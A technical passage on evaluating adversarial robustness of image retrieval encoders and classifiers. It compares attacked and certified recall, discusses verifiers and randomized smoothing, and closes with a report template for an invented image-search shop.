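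ACT trains with 20 PGD steps and the evaluation uses 100, so this failure is less likely. The evaluation attack also works well on the ordinary encoder, cutting its recall at 40 on MNIST from 100% to 27%. But the attack promotes only one wrong image, so ACT's scores at larger K need to be tested with an attack that targets those values of K.

### Working on the gap from both sides

A weak attack and loose bounds can both widen the gap for the same model. To find the cause, the evaluator should keep the model fixed and change one method at a time. If a stronger attack lowers the attacked figure, the old attack missed damaging changes. If a tighter proof raises the certified figure, the old bounds were too loose.

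Only the undecided queries need this extra work. For TBT on MNIST at K = 1, these are about 790 of the 1,000 queries. It is best to try a stronger attack on the queries with a small margin and a tighter proof on those with a large margin.

The evaluator can strengthen the attack by adding steps and restarts, using the loss L_K and keeping the worst result for each query. The easiest way to improve the proof for query attacks is to compare the relevant and wrong candidates directly instead of bounding each distance separately. For a smoothed model, the evaluator can draw more noisy copies. The evaluator can also recompute the certified figure by counting the wrong candidates that could overtake one relevant item. If the figure rises, part of the gap came from the CR formula rather than the bounds.

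A certified recall of zero is more informative when the evaluator plots both figures against the attack budget. If the proof starts to fail at a budget of 0.001 and the attack starts to succeed at 0.2, the true limit lies somewhere in that 200-fold range, and a better proof or attack should narrow the range.

A nearly flat attacked curve is a reason to check what the attack optimizes. Xia and colleagues tested a smoothed CLIP encoder on images from 50 ImageNet classes. The attack, a version of PGD with adaptive steps, lowered the cosine similarity between the attacked and clean embeddings. At an l2 budget of 16, it rotated the embedding by at least 60 degrees for 99.4% of images, but accuracy was still 86.2%, compared with 86.8% at a budget of 0.5.

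The attack therefore met its own objective without affecting classification. Xia and colleagues explain that an embedding can move far without crossing a class boundary, which is true, but an attacker would look for the boundary. At a budget of 1, their certified accuracy is 50.0% and their attacked accuracy is 87.0%. Much of that 37-point gap could be due to a weak attack, and attacking the margin between the right class and its nearest rival would be a much better test.

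### How far classifiers have closed the gap

Classifier research has stronger tools for both kinds of figure. A complete verifier splits a hard case into smaller ones until it proves each one robust or finds a damaging input. Given enough time, it decides every case, but in practice researchers set a time limit, and the cases that reach it stay undecided.

*CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) uses such a verifier to compare training methods under the same conditions. The table gives some of its CIFAR-10 results. PGD trains on attacked images, IBP trains with interval bounds, and SABR and MTL-IBP combine the two.

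| Budget | Training | No attack | Attacked | Certified | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | PGD | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% | about 72 |
| 2/255 | IBP | 67.49% | 56.10% | 55.99% | 0.11 |
| 2/255 | SABR | 77.86% | 65.56% | 63.61% | 1.95 |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 67.69% | 64.41% | 3.28 |
| 8/255 | PGD | 78.71% | 35.93% | about 0% | about 36 |
| 8/255 | IBP | 48.51% | 35.48% | 35.28% | 0.20 |
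| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.28% | 36.02% | 35.41% | 0.61 |

The certified scores of zero for PGD training are extrapolated from ten images. Mao and colleagues stopped testing after the verifier failed to certify any of the first ten within 1,000 seconds each. If those images are typical, ten failures out of ten are compatible with a true certified rate of up to about 26%. Testing all 10,000 images at that speed would take 116 days on one machine.

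Certified training nearly closes the gap, but it produces a different model. At 2/255, MTL-IBP has a gap of 3.28 points, but it loses almost 10 points of ordinary accuracy and 5 points of attacked accuracy compared with PGD training. Its small gap therefore doesn't show whether the PGD model is less robust than its attacked accuracy suggests or more robust than its certified accuracy suggests. Only a better attack or proof for the PGD model itself could show that.

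The gap measures how much the attack and the certificate leave undecided, which can be small even for a poor model. IBP has the smallest gap at 2/255, yet MTL-IBP beats it by more than 8 points on all three scores.

Training a model to be certifiable sometimes also improves its accuracy under attack. De Palma and colleagues found that plain IBP training beat training with a ten-step PGD attack on CIFAR-10 at large perturbation budgets, with shallower networks and longer training. They also found that training with more attack steps gives tighter interval bounds, even though that training doesn't optimize for them. So an encoder like ACT's may have somewhat tighter bounds than an ordinary one and still be far from certifiable with IBP.

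More computing time helps less than one might expect. Kaulen and colleagues cut the verifier's time limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 seconds to 100 and still found the same best trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, total verification time fell from 1,311 hours to 208. They also found that progress at larger perturbation budgets has stalled, which fits the nearly equal certified scores at 8/255 in the table.

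Nobody seems to have run a complete verifier on a retrieval encoder. The TBT encoder would be a good candidate because it has only six layers and its input images are tiny.

### Comparisons to avoid

Recall measured on the plain encoder, with or without an attack, can't be used to judge a certificate for its smoothed version. Xia and colleagues certify image-to-caption search on the MS COCO photo collection. For the SigLIP 2 encoder, they list a clean top-1 score of 67.7% at all three noise levels, so that score probably describes the encoder without noise. Their certified score at a budget of zero is 65.4% at the lowest noise level and 43.9% at the highest. At the highest noise level, the certified score falls to 13.0% at a budget of 0.125. That is about 55 points below the clean score, but about 24 of those points are already lost at a budget of zero, where there is no attack.

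The best attacked score and the best certified score often come from different models. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the best attacked score that Mao and colleagues report is 72.42%, and the best certified score is 64.41%, 8 points lower. But the model with the best certified score has a gap of only 3.28 points between its own two scores. De Palma and colleagues describe the wide gap between the best defences of each kind, which is a fair way to compare two research fields but a poor measure of how loose the proofs are.

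Attacks and certificates should also cover the same candidates. Kakizaki and colleagues attack 100 wrong images but certify against changes to all 1,000, so an evaluator can't attribute the whole gap between the two figures to loose bounds.

Recall figures for candidate sets of different sizes aren't comparable. Suppose a relevant image is closer to the query than 99.9% of wrong images. Among 1,000 wrong images, about one ranks ahead of it, so the query is a hit at K = 10. Among two million, about 2,000 rank ahead of it, so the query is a miss even at K = 100. The image-attribution tests in *ARIA* used two million distractors, so their 85.1% recall at 1 under attack was much harder to achieve than it would have been with 1,000 candidates. That score also includes any errors from the compressed, approximate index used for the search.

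Leaving out abstentions when calculating certified recall raises the score without improving the model. RetrievalGuard abstains on about 14% of queries when it uses 10,000 noisy copies. If it certified 50 out of 100 queries and abstained on 14, certified recall would be 50%, but dividing by only the other 86 queries would give 58%.

With an error rate of 0.01 per query, up to ten false certificates are expected in 1,000 queries, so the rate also doesn't give 99% confidence in the whole score. If the errors are independent, there is a 99% chance of at most 18 false certificates, so an evaluator who can't rerun the test could subtract 1.8 percentage points from the certified figure.

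Some published results include no attacked recall to compare with certified recall. Kakizaki and colleagues report none for their high-resolution experiments, and Xia and colleagues report none for caption search. In the Kakizaki experiment on bird photos, at K = 300 and a budget of 0.01, certified recall is 65% and recall without an attack is at least 85%, so the true robust recall could be anything from 65% to 100%.

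The attack adds too little computation to justify leaving it out. The certificate for one query already takes 101,000 runs of the encoder. A 100-step attack that averages its gradient over 100 noisy copies needs 10,000 gradient computations per query, which take about as long as 30,000 encoder runs. Ranking the attacked query would need another large set of noisy copies, but the total would still be of the same order of magnitude as for the certificate alone.

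### Certificates on live queries

A live query has no relevance label, so its certificate shows only that the ranking is stable. *Position* gives the example of a classifier that always returns the same answer with the same confidence. Every input gets a certificate, but most of the answers are wrong. The fixed list in the first table is the search equivalent.

*Position* concludes that the absence of a certificate is the only reliable information a deployed method gives. That information is of little use for retrieval at present. The TBT encoder has no certificate for a relevant first result on 85% of MNIST queries, but it answers almost all of those queries correctly. If it issued a warning for every uncertified query, most of the warnings would be false alarms.

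Publishing certificates can also help an attacker. A certified radius reveals how far an altered image must be from the original before an attack can work. *Position* recommends showing certificates only to people with trusted access. An operator can publish overall certified recall and keep the radius for each query private.

### A report for one invented system

The template below describes an invented shop that searches its product photos by image. Every entry affects how a reader should interpret the scores.

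| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Recall version | at least one relevant photo in the first K |
| Queries | 500 photos, none used for training or tuning |
| Candidates | 20,000 product photos, four relevant to each query |
| Search method | exact search over all candidates |
| Model scored | encoder averaged over noise on the query, σ = 0.25; no noise on stored photos |
| Attacker | alters the query only, l2 budget 0.25, pixel values from 0 to 1 |
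| Attack | PGD on L_K, 100 steps, ten restarts, gradients averaged over 100 noisy copies, worst result for each query |
| Certificate | direct comparison with every wrong candidate, 100,000 noisy copies |
| Chance of a false certificate | 0.00002 per query and K, so at most 1% for all 500 queries at each K |
| Abstentions | count as uncertified |
| Not covered | altered or added product photos; the live search, which averages only 1,000 noisy copies |

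Tuning on separate queries matters because Kaulen and colleagues found that classifier results were always worse when they chose the settings on separate validation images instead of the test set. If the same queries were used for tuning and reporting, each proof would still be valid, but the certified share would overstate how many new queries the method can certify.

The scores use the same 500 queries in every row. A query that misses before the attack also counts as a miss afterwards.

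| Score | K = 1 | K = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Same random list for every query | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| Plain encoder, no attack | 78% | 92% |
| Smoothed model, no attack | 60% | 82% |
| Smoothed model, attacked | 43% | 71% |
| Smoothed model, certified | 14% | 38% |
| Undecided | 29% | 33% |
| Abstentions | 7% | 6% |

For these queries, true robust recall at 10 is between 38% and 71%. Each figure has a sampling error of about 4 points, so the range for similar queries in general is roughly 34% to 75%. Even without an attack, smoothing lowers recall at 10 by 10 points and recall at 1 by 18 points.

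The evaluator then randomly picks 50 of the 165 queries that are undecided at K = 10. A longer attack breaks three of them, and a proof with a million noisy copies certifies 14. If the same proportions hold for the other undecided queries, running both tests on all 165 would narrow the range for the test set to about 47% to 69%. Most of the narrowing would come from the proof, so the shop should use its next computing budget for more noisy copies.
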